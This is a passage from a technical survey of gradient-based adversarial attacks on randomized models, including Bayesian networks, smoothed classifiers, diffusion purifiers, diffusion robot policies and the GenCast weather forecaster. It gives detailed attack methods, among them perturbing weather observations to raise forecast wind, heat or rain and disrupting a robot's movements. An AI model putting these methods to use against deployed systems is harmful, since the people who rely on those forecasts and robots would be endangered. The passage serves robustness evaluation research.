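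Another defence resizes each image at random and places it at a random position inside a larger blank frame, which gives about 12,500 combinations. Its inventors attacked a small fixed set of combinations, which left the accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. But an attacker can sample new combinations at each step instead of going through them all, and doing so reduced the accuracy to 0%. The earlier perturbations had overfitted to the fixed set. Reusing noise draws when attacking a forecaster carries the same risk.

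### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes and averages its probabilities over two draws of its weights. For the correct class, the draws give $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.2$. The average is 0.55, so the classifier is right. The attacker can change two input numbers. The first lowers $p_1$ at a rate of 1, and the second lowers $p_2$ at a rate of 0.5. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and there are two ways to combine it with the average:

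$$\nabla\Big[-\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\Big] = -\frac{\nabla p_1+\nabla p_2}{p_1+p_2} = (0.91,\ 0.45),$$

$$\nabla\Big[\frac{-\log p_1-\log p_2}{2}\Big] = -\frac12\Big(\frac{\nabla p_1}{p_1}+\frac{\nabla p_2}{p_2}\Big) = (0.56,\ 1.25).$$

A step of length 0.1 along the first gradient lowers the average probability to 0.494, so the classifier is now wrong. A step of the same length along the second gradient lowers it only to 0.507, so the classifier is still right. The second gradient divides each draw's contribution by that draw's probability, so most of the step goes toward lowering the probability on the draw that was already wrong.

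If a model averages its probabilities before it makes a prediction, the attacker should use the loss of the averaged probabilities. Averaging the losses instead treats each draw as a separate model, which suits the camera attack because the classifier classifies each photograph separately. The loss in that attack is also based on the target class, so the photographs that do not yet fool the classifier get the most weight.

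The gradient of the average loss equals the gradient of the loss of the average output if the loss is linear in the model's outputs, as the difference between two class scores is. With cross-entropy loss, the logarithm makes the second gradient biased, like other plug-in gradients. But for a given batch, the logarithm only rescales the gradient of the average probability, which is unbiased. This rescaling doesn't affect the many attacks that normalise each step or use only the signs of the gradient.

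### Smoothed classifiers

A classifier with randomised smoothing returns its most common answer over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for such classifiers in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

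changes the answer. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The guarantee also provides a check on attacks. No attack can push accuracy below the certified level, so the gap between the two shows how much an attack might be missing.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) designed an attack for these models in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They attacked the average of the class probabilities rather than the vote, because a vote jumps from one class to another. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacking the average of the losses and found it ineffective.

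With one noise sample per step, Salman and colleagues' new attack did worse than an ordinary attack that ignored the noise. It became stronger with more samples, up to 128, and then barely improved. The attack reuses the same noise at every step for stability, so with one sample it uses only one noisy version of the image throughout. This may explain part of the poor result.

The noisy copy $x+\delta+\eta$ is drawn from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the perturbation $\delta$, so the score-function estimator also applies. It averages $F(x+\delta+\eta)\,\eta/\sigma^2$ over draws of $\eta$, where $F$ is the base classifier's probability of the correct class. Salman and colleagues found the resulting attack quite weak and suspected that high variance was the reason.

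A rough calculation supports them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the estimator adds noise to the gradient for each one. If the average probability is 0.5, the noise in a 128-sample estimate is at least six times as long as the true gradient, whatever $\sigma$ is. Their formula has no baseline, and subtracting the average probability as one would help most when the base classifier's output varies little with the noise.

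Salman and colleagues also trained classifiers on these adversarial examples. This raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%, even with only one to eight samples per step.

### An attack on one set of draws and a prediction from another

After the attack, the model makes its prediction with new random draws rather than the ones the attacker used. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) analysed how this mismatch affects an attack.

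Let $m_k(x)$ be the correct class's lead over a wrong class $k$, computed from the prediction samples. If the class scores are linear in the input, the lead after the attack is

$$m_k(x+\delta) = m_k(x) - \|\nabla m_k\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\alpha_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction that reduces this lead fastest. If the model was right before the attack, it stays right exactly when, for every wrong class with $\cos\alpha_k > 0$,

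$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m_k(x)}{\|\nabla m_k\|\cos\alpha_k}.$$

The numerator is the original lead, so a confident prediction is harder to overturn. The gradient's length $\|\nabla m_k\|$ is the fastest rate at which the lead can fall. These two terms also determine the robustness of a classifier without randomness. The cosine measures how well the attacker aimed. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and a gradient of length 0.5, a perfectly aimed perturbation needs a length of 0.6 to make class $k$ win. At an angle of 60 degrees it needs a length of 1.2, and at 90 degrees or more no length is enough.

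Real networks are not linear, so Däubener and Fischer also prove a version of the condition for smooth networks, which adds half the smoothness constant times $\|\delta\|$ to the denominator. In their tests, this version was too conservative to be of much use, while the linear condition predicted accuracy well for small perturbations.

Each of the two gradients is the mean gradient $\mu$ plus sampling noise. Däubener and Fischer give no formula for the expected angle, but a simple approximation works when the noise is spread over many input numbers. Let $V$ be the total variance of a single-draw gradient divided by $\|\mu\|^2$. For a one-step attack with $L_A$ attack samples and $L_P$ prediction samples,

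$$\cos\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+V/L_A)(1+V/L_P)}}.$$

With $V = 100$ and 100 prediction samples, this gives:

| Attack samples | Cosine | Average fall in the lead, relative to a perfect attack on the average model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 95% |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 100% |

Even with unlimited attack samples, an angle of 45 degrees remains, because the prediction still uses a random gradient that the attacker can't foresee. Däubener and Fischer conclude that more attack samples can reduce the advantage of randomness but never remove it.

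That is true compared with an attacker who knows the model's future draws. But the last column suggests that, on average, the remaining angle gives no more protection than using the exact average model. The noise turns the prediction gradient away from $\mu$ but also makes it longer, by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+V/L_P}$, and the two effects cancel in the product $\|\nabla m_k\|\cos\alpha_k$. With unlimited attack samples, the lead therefore falls on average by $\|\mu\|\,\|\delta\|$, as it would without randomness. An input near the boundary may still survive some draws and not others by chance.

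The number of prediction samples should hardly matter, because of the same cancellation. Using more samples makes the model easier to attack by reducing the angle, but harder to attack by shortening the gradient.

### Tests on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10

Däubener and Fischer tested several kinds of random network. On FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, they used a Bayesian network and an "infinite mixture", which also has random weights but is trained directly to make its averaged prediction accurate. They also trained networks with noisy inputs, and on CIFAR-10 they used large networks with dropout.

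In the main experiments, the attacker took one gradient step using 1 to 100 samples, or up to 1,000 for some networks, and the model used 100 samples to predict. More attack samples lowered the accuracy of every network, but the effect levelled off at different sample counts. The Bayesian network's accuracy fell only slightly between 100 and 1,000 samples, and one dropout network's accuracy hardly changed beyond five. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, another network's accuracy fell from 48.0% with one sample to 43.9% with ten, while its average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.27.

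Their measurements allow a rough estimate of how many samples an attacker needs. The average gradient length and variance imply a $V$ of about 3 for the Bayesian network and about 28 for the infinite mixture. By the approximation above, a one-step attack would reach 95% of its full effect with about 27 samples on the Bayesian network and 260 on the infinite mixture. Ten samples would therefore be nearly enough for a fair test of the Bayesian network but far too few for the infinite mixture.

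They then fixed the attack at 100 samples and varied the number of prediction samples:

| Network | Accuracy without attack: 1 sample | 100 samples | Accuracy under attack: 1 sample | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Noisy inputs (variance 0.1) | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout (60%) | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

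The infinite mixture gained the most under attack, but it also gained twice as much on unaltered images, so the gain under attack probably reflects better predictions in general. For smoothed classifiers, Salman and colleagues found that accuracy under attack did rise with more prediction samples. Those classifiers abstain when the vote is too close. Abstaining counts as a failure, and it happens more often with few samples.

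Among otherwise similar networks, the ones with more variable predictions kept higher accuracy under attack, even when the attacker took 100 steps. Däubener and Fischer attribute this to the larger angles. However, the more variable networks also had slightly shorter mean gradients, which would make them more robust even without randomness at prediction time. Part of the infinite mixture's advantage arose because its probabilities were often so close to 1 that the gradient vanished. An attack on the scores before their conversion to probabilities did better.

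### Does randomness protect a model or only hide its gradient?

*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) made one of the best-known claims that randomness protects a model. Liu, Li and colleagues found that a Bayesian network had no robustness by itself but did much better than an ordinary network when they trained both on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.035 per pixel value, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary one. Their attack drew new weights once per step. They argued that the noise would cancel over many steps, and reported that going from 20 to 1,000 steps made little difference.

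Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test on STL-10, another image collection, but averaged gradients over several draws at each step:

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary network | Bayesian, one draw per step | Bayesian, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 30.6% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| 0.07 | 10.8% | 21.1% | 8.6% |

The Bayesian network's advantage disappeared. Zimmermann used 150 steps and found that more steps did not help. When he also trained the Bayesian network against the stronger attack, it did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 31.2% and 13.4%, but he thought the difference might only reflect the choice of training settings.

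Noise can cancel over the steps of an attack on a forecaster. It didn't cancel over 1,000 steps here, likely because the standard attack on images uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose one entry is $+10$ for 20% of weight draws and $-1$ for the rest. Its mean is $+1.2$, so the pixel should move up, but 80% of single-draw steps move it down, and taking more steps doesn't correct this. If the attacker averages 40 draws before taking the sign, the step moves the pixel up about 97% of the time.

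Another line of research held that Bayesian networks are robust even without adversarial training. Its theoretical argument is that, for very large networks with unlimited data, the gradients of different weight draws cancel out on average. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, do not dispute this theory, but they examined the code behind the experiments and found several errors:

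- The attacks averaged the gradients of separate losses, or used one random network, instead of differentiating the loss of the average prediction.
- Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which made many gradients exactly zero.
- The code applied softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a certain prediction into a probability of just 0.23, which greatly distorts the loss.

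One of the earlier papers had reported 97% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits for a network with weights sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one of the most accurate ways to sample from a posterior. Correcting the errors reduced the network's accuracy under attack to 2.2%.

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods and attacked them using 40 steps with ten samples per step. On CIFAR-10, where they could apply only three of the methods, the Bayesian networks kept 4.2% to 5.3% accuracy and an ordinary network kept 4.7%, all worse than guessing. They found no significant difference for smaller perturbations either.

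This evidence is stronger than Däubener and Fischer's on whether randomness itself protects, because it includes ordinary networks as a comparison, while they mostly compared random networks with each other. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) also treat Bayesian models as vulnerable in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. They write that robustness is "not guaranteed" despite early hopes, and cite several successful attacks. Their defence models the attacker explicitly and does not rely on random weights alone.

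Noise can still protect a model, as it does in randomised smoothing. The guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited samples, because averaging over noisy inputs makes the function itself less sensitive to small perturbations. Random weights offer no such guarantee in general. A defence that works only while the attacker uses few samples just increases the computation an attack needs.

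### What a fair test should report

According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose a random defence now have to check that it does not merely obfuscate gradients. But the effort behind published tests varies widely:

| Defence tested | Samples per step | Steps | Samples per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network with adversarial training (2018) | 1 | 20, with a check up to 1,000 | 10–20 |
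| Smoothed classifiers (2019) | 1–128 | 20 | 100,000 |
| Bayesian networks (2024) | 10 | 40 | 100 |

A report of an attack needs to give both the number of samples per step and the number of steps, because the two are not interchangeable when the attack uses the sign of the gradient. It should also specify whether the attacker draws new samples at each step. The best evidence that an attack used enough samples is a curve of accuracy against samples per step that has flattened, as in Salman and colleagues' experiments. A single sample count, such as ten, is weak evidence because networks differ so much in $V$.

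The tester can also check the noise in the gradient with little extra compute, by estimating the gradient twice at the same input, with independent batches of the same size, and measuring the cosine between the two estimates. By the approximation above, the cosine between either estimate and the true mean gradient is about the square root of the measured cosine. If the two estimates have a cosine of 0.25, each has a cosine of about 0.5 with the true gradient. The tester should repeat this check at several points during the attack, because the noise may grow as the input approaches a decision boundary.

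Gradients can agree across batches and still be wrong, for example when an overflow error makes them all zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several ways to detect such failures. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed, many small steps should do better than one large step, and random search should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. Feng and colleagues advise keeping dropout on but freezing normalisation layers, which otherwise adjust to the batch of test images. If the attack still fails, they suggest fixing a few weight draws and attacking the result as an ordinary network.

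Finally, the tester should evaluate each finished perturbation many times with new draws, using as many samples per prediction as the deployed model. The results depend on how success is defined. A perturbation that fools the model on 90% of draws will fool all of ten predictions only 35% of the time. If it works on just 10% of draws, it will still fool at least one of ten predictions 65% of the time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner required ten out of ten for some of their results, to rule out lucky draws as the explanation. An average success rate over many draws is easier to compare between papers.

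## Diffusion models, where the full sampling process is too long to differentiate

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Its network learns to do this from real data with different amounts of added noise, called noise levels. At each step the network estimates the clean output, and the sampler moves part of the way towards that estimate. Many image generators and some robot controllers work this way.

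So does GenCast, a weather model from Google, which Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. Its input is the two most recent states of the global weather, $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, each with more than five million values. One denoising step is

$$z_{i+1} = d\big(x_{t-1},\,x_t,\,z_i,\,\sigma_i,\,\sigma_{i+1}\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the partly denoised forecast and the noise level falls from $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma_{i+1}$. After 40 steps, $z$ is one possible state of the weather 12 hours later. GenCast then treats that state as an observation and starts again from new noise to forecast the next 12 hours. A two-day forecast therefore takes $4 \times 40 = 160$ passes through the network.

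For fixed noise, the forecast is a differentiable function of the input, so the pathwise estimator applies in principle. The score-function estimator needs a density, and a sampler whose only randomness is its starting noise does not provide one. Some samplers add fresh Gaussian noise at every step, which gives each step a simple density. *You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions researchers who fine-tune image generators with policy gradients, which rely on such densities. But in a weather attack, each of the millions of sampled values would add noise to the gradient estimate, including values for places far from the target.

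The pathwise estimator is hard to use here because the sampling chain is long and backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every network pass. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2 GB image model needs up to 25 GB after five denoising passes. At that rate, 160 passes would need roughly 740 GB. GenCast's developers avoided this memory use in training because the network learns each denoising step separately. An attacker who wants the gradient of the finished forecast cannot treat the steps separately.

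### Checkpointing: exact but slow

For a diffusion model, checkpointing works as follows:

1. Run the whole chain and store only the partly denoised output after each step.
2. Start at the last step. Rerun that step alone from its stored input, this time keeping its intermediate results.
3. Backpropagate through that step, then discard the intermediate results.
4. Repeat for the step before it, until the gradient reaches the model's input.

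The stored outputs are small compared with the network's internal results. At four bytes per value, a weather state takes about 20 MB, so all 160 take about 3.2 GB. The gradient is exact, but each step now requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

Most tests of this technique come from diffusion-based purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. An attacker has to differentiate through the denoising to reach the image. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier checkpointing code and found several errors that made purification look more robust than it is:

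- Rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.
- Some code did not reuse the same random noise when it recomputed a step, which matters if the purifier's guidance depends on that noise.
- In purifiers that use the original image to guide each step, the code ignored the gradient through the guidance.

Rerunning an earlier attack, DiffHammer, with corrected gradients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 22.7% to 10.2% for the purifier DiffPure and from 27.5% to 7.8% for the purifier GDMP. An image counted as correct only if all ten purified copies were classified correctly.

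Omitting the guidance gradient overstated robustness the most in tests of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the image only as guidance. Its original evaluation reported 92.7% accuracy under attack. When the attack included the guidance gradient, accuracy was 25.8% by majority vote over 128 purified copies, and 2.7% if a single wrong copy counted as a failure. GenCast also starts from pure noise, so any attack on it depends entirely on the gradient through the conditioning input.

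The adjoint method needs even less memory, but it doesn't reduce computing time either. It treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards to obtain the gradient. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) uses it to attack detectors of AI-generated images. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy against an attack using the adjoint method, but only 46.8% when they instead backpropagated through a version with fewer denoising steps.

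### Attacking one noise level at a time

The cheapest attacks avoid the chain altogether. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, introduced AdvDM to stop image generators from imitating an artist's paintings. The artist adds a small perturbation that makes the painting hard for the model to learn from. With the scaling simplified, AdvDM maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\eta}\big[\|\eta - \hat\eta(x+\delta+\sigma\eta,\ \sigma)\|^2\big],$$

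where $\eta$ is the added noise and $\hat\eta$ is the network's prediction of it. This is the loss used to train the model. Each gradient step draws one noise level and one $\eta$, then backpropagates through a single network pass.

The perturbation doesn't affect the distribution of $\sigma$ or $\eta$, so this is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected training loss, rather than of an expected output. Liang and colleagues use that loss as a proxy for how improbable the painting is under the model. However, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability, so increasing it does not guarantee that the painting becomes less probable.

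Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, adapted the idea to robots. Their model receives a camera image $x$ and generates a sequence of movements. For a targeted attack, called DP-Attacker, they choose an unwanted sequence $y^\star$ and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\eta}\big[\|\eta - \hat\eta(y^\star+\sigma\eta,\ \sigma,\ x+\delta)\|^2\big].$$

If the network predicts the noise on $y^\star$ well, $y^\star$ tends to be a plausible response from the model to the image. The attack therefore resembles minimising the KL divergence to a target distribution, since both make chosen outputs more probable.

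The gradient of an expected output describes how the model's own samples would move. DP-Attacker, by contrast, shows the network only noisy versions of $y^\star$, never its own partly denoised samples. If those samples are far from $y^\star$, making $y^\star$ slightly more plausible may hardly change them. The attacker also has to specify a complete output. For a weather model, this would mean choosing millions of values, even if the attacker cares only about the wind in one city.

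The shortcut nevertheless worked well on robots. Chen and colleagues compared it with backpropagation through the whole chain and through a chain of eight steps. The robot had to lift a block, and without an attack it succeeded in all 50 trials:

| Gradient | Time per attack | Robot's success, untargeted attack | Robot's success, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | about 70 s | 100% | 52% |
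| Eight denoising steps | about 6 s | 90% | 24% |
| Single noise level | 1–2 s | 62% | 2% |

They suspect that randomness in sampling weakened the attacks on the generated movements. All the attacks took 50 steps using only the sign of each gradient entry, which can make such noise hard to average out. The experiment also measured only whether the robot failed, so an attack could succeed by disrupting its movements without steering them accurately to $y^\star$.

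Another reason may be specific to these robots. Chen and colleagues found that their perturbations greatly changed the output of the encoder, the part of the model that summarises the camera image. If every denoising step uses the same summary, the gradient from any one step could be enough to find a perturbation that corrupts it.

### What goes wrong in a single denoising step

A single network pass can also produce a rough forecast. The attacker draws a noise level, starts from pure noise of that strength, and has the network remove all of it at once. The attack still targets a statistic of the forecast, but the forecast is distorted.

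Suppose the next value is Gaussian with mean $u$ and standard deviation 1, where $u$ is the input. A perfect denoiser that receives a noisy value $z$ at level $\sigma$ returns the average of all clean values that could have produced it:

$$D(z,\sigma) = \frac{\sigma^2 u + z}{\sigma^2+1}.$$

To reduce the noise only to a lower level $\sigma'$, a standard sampler moves to $D + (\sigma'/\sigma)(z-D)$. We can then work out the effect of each shortcut exactly. The last column uses the cube of the output as the statistic, standing in for the nonlinear network that processes this value at the next time step. All gradients are at $u = 1$:

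| Sampling process | Gradient of the mean | Standard deviation | Gradient of the mean cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| One step from $\sigma = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One step from $\sigma = 100$ | 1.00 | 0.01 | 3.00 |
| Two steps, from 100 to 1 to 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 3.72 |
| Exact distribution | 1 | 1 | 6 |

At a low noise level, the denoiser treats $z$ as almost clean and returns it nearly unchanged, so the input has little influence. At a high noise level, $z$ contains almost no information and the denoiser returns the mean forecast. The gradient of the mean is then correct, but the random variation is lost, which causes the same error as replacing each draw with its mean. Dou and colleagues describe a related problem in image generation, where one-step estimates of the clean image are often blurry or unrealistic.

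Two steps restore some of the variation and keep the gradient of the mean almost correct. The gradient of the mean cube is still well below 6, so two steps reduce the bias but don't remove it.

### Two denoising steps in place of 40

Imgrund and colleagues used such a shortened chain on GenCast. In their experiments, it has two denoising steps for each 12 hours of forecast. One gradient estimate works as follows:

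1. Divide the noise levels used in training into two intervals, one high and one low, and draw a level from each.
2. Draw starting noise at the high level. Denoise it to the low level, then from there to zero.
3. Use the result as an input for the next 12 hours, and repeat until the forecast covers two days.
4. Compute the statistic, such as the wind speed at the target location, and backpropagate through all eight network passes to the perturbation.

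Drawing from separate intervals ensures that every forecast includes both a high and a low noise level. *Make the Most of Everything* (2025) uses a similar division to protect images from imitation. But it computes a separate one-step gradient for each interval and combines these gradients, whereas the weather attack passes the output of one denoising step to the next.

This pathwise estimator is unbiased for the shortened two-step forecaster but generally biased for the real 40-step model, and averaging more samples does not remove the bias.

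The attack takes 50 gradient steps, each with new noise and one sampled forecast. It reduces the variance through momentum, a running average of recent gradients:

$$m_i = \beta\,m_{i-1} + (1-\beta)\,\tilde g_i.$$

Here $\tilde g_i$ is the new gradient after the attacker subtracts its mean for each weather variable and caps its standard deviation at 1. The cap prevents one extreme sample from dominating the average. With $\beta = 0.9$, for example, the variance of $m_i$ settles at 1/19 of a single gradient's variance if the perturbation changes slowly. The step size also falls from twice the perturbation limit to about one fiftieth of that limit, which lets the attack settle despite the remaining noise.

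A complete attack with the shortened gradient needs 400 forward passes and 400 backward passes. Checking the result with five full forecasts takes 800 forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, an exact gradient with checkpointing would take about 27 times as much computation as the shortened one.

### Results on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random date in 2022 for each. They tried to raise the wind speed, temperature or precipitation forecast for two days ahead. They evaluated each attack on the median of five forecasts from the full model.

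The perturbation had a mean of zero and a limited standard deviation for each weather variable. The researchers give the largest limit as a 0.25% increase in noise, relative to the typical error of a short-range forecast. This could mean that the perturbation's standard deviation is at most 0.25% of that error. It could also mean that the total standard deviation rises by up to 0.25%. In that case, the perturbation's standard deviation could be about 7% of the error, because the variances of independent errors add.

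At this limit, the attack raised the forecasts by large amounts on average. To find out why it worked, the researchers also removed parts of the method and repeated 200 of the 1,500 attacks:

| | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation over 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average increase at the largest limit | 30.7 m/s | 24.6 °C | 221 mm |
| Effect kept without momentum and decreasing steps | 89% | 93% | 54% |
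| Effect kept with a single noise level | 59% | 72% | 34% |
| Effect kept without either improvement | 56% | 63% | 18% |

The improved approximation mattered more than the optimiser for all three variables. Momentum and smaller steps made more difference for precipitation than for the other two, perhaps because its gradient is noisier. Some sampled forecasts can have no rain while others have heavy rain, so a single sample may be a poor estimate of the average.

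The full method also beat versions of AdvDM and DP-Attacker adapted to GenCast. Neither of those raised wind speed or precipitation enough to count as extreme weather, which the researchers defined as the top 1% of deviations from normal. The full method did, with a noise increase of about 0.08% for wind and less than 0.05% for precipitation. This comparison is weaker evidence about gradient estimation than the table, because the rival attacks may differ from the full method in more than the number of noise levels.

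Using the median makes the test stricter in some cases, because the attack raises an average, and a few extreme forecasts can raise an average without changing the median. If 40% of sampled forecasts contain heavy rain, the median of five will indicate heavy rain only 32% of the time. A median of five is also noisy at any one location, although much of that noise averages out over 100 locations.

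In another test, the attack lowered the forecast temperature during the 2006 European heat wave too far, to only 5–10 °C around the North Sea. Imgrund and colleagues suggest aiming for a specific temperature instead. But if the attacker minimized the squared distance to that target, they would need at least two sampled forecasts per step to avoid adding the bias of a plug-in gradient.

### How close is the shortened gradient to the full one?

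Imgrund and colleagues did not compare their gradient with the full gradient from all 40 steps, or run an attack with the full gradient. Their approximation is good enough to move the forecast a long way, but their results don't show how much further an exact gradient could move it, or how much smaller the perturbation could be.

Studies of purification provide some indirect evidence, because Lee and Kim's shortcut also replaces a long denoising process with a shorter one. Against GDMP, Kassis and colleagues reduced accuracy to 19.5% with exact gradients, compared with 24.5% for the shortcut. Against DiffPure, their exact gradients reduced accuracy to 48.1%, a slightly weaker attack than the 46.8% Lee and Kim had reported. These figures can't isolate the effect of the shortcut, because the attacks differed in other ways and Kassis and colleagues used only ten gradient steps. But they suggest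 that the shortcut weakens attacks on purifiers only slightly. It could weaken attacks on GenCast more, since errors in one 12-hour forecast affect the next.

More exact gradients do not always produce stronger attacks either. Dou and colleagues altered the starting noise of an image generator to make a classifier mislabel the resulting image. To compute each gradient, they ran the full sampling process but backpropagated through only one network pass. This attack succeeded for 96% of 1,179 images, compared with about 52% for each of two methods that backpropagate through the whole process. Each gradient took 1.6 seconds, while the other two methods took 19 and 30.

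They attribute the difference to exploding gradients, since in a separate fine-tuning experiment the gradient's size rose sharply with the number of steps in the backward pass. But they report only one learning rate for the attack, 0.1, and a smaller one might have helped the other methods.

Their theoretical support for the shortcut is weak. To bound its error, they assume that each update of the whole denoising path brings any two paths closer together. This assumption fails because the update, as they define it, copies the starting noise unchanged, so two paths that differ only in that noise cannot get closer.

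The shortcut could also badly misjudge the influence of a forecaster's input, which enters at every denoising step. In the Gaussian example, adding up the direct effect of $u$ at each of many small steps, starting from $\sigma = 100$, gives a gradient of about 4.6 instead of 1, because the shortcut ignores that later steps undo much of what earlier ones do. This may not matter to an attacker who uses only the direction of the gradient, provided that the error is similar for all inputs.

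A direct test on GenCast would be feasible. Each attack with the full gradient would take 27 times the usual computation, so ten would take less than a fifth of the computation used for the original 1,500 attacks. Another test would be to average many gradients of each kind at the same input and measure the angle between the two averages. A check that needs less computation is to repeat some attacks with four and eight denoising steps per 12 hours. If the effect on the full model keeps growing, two steps were too few.
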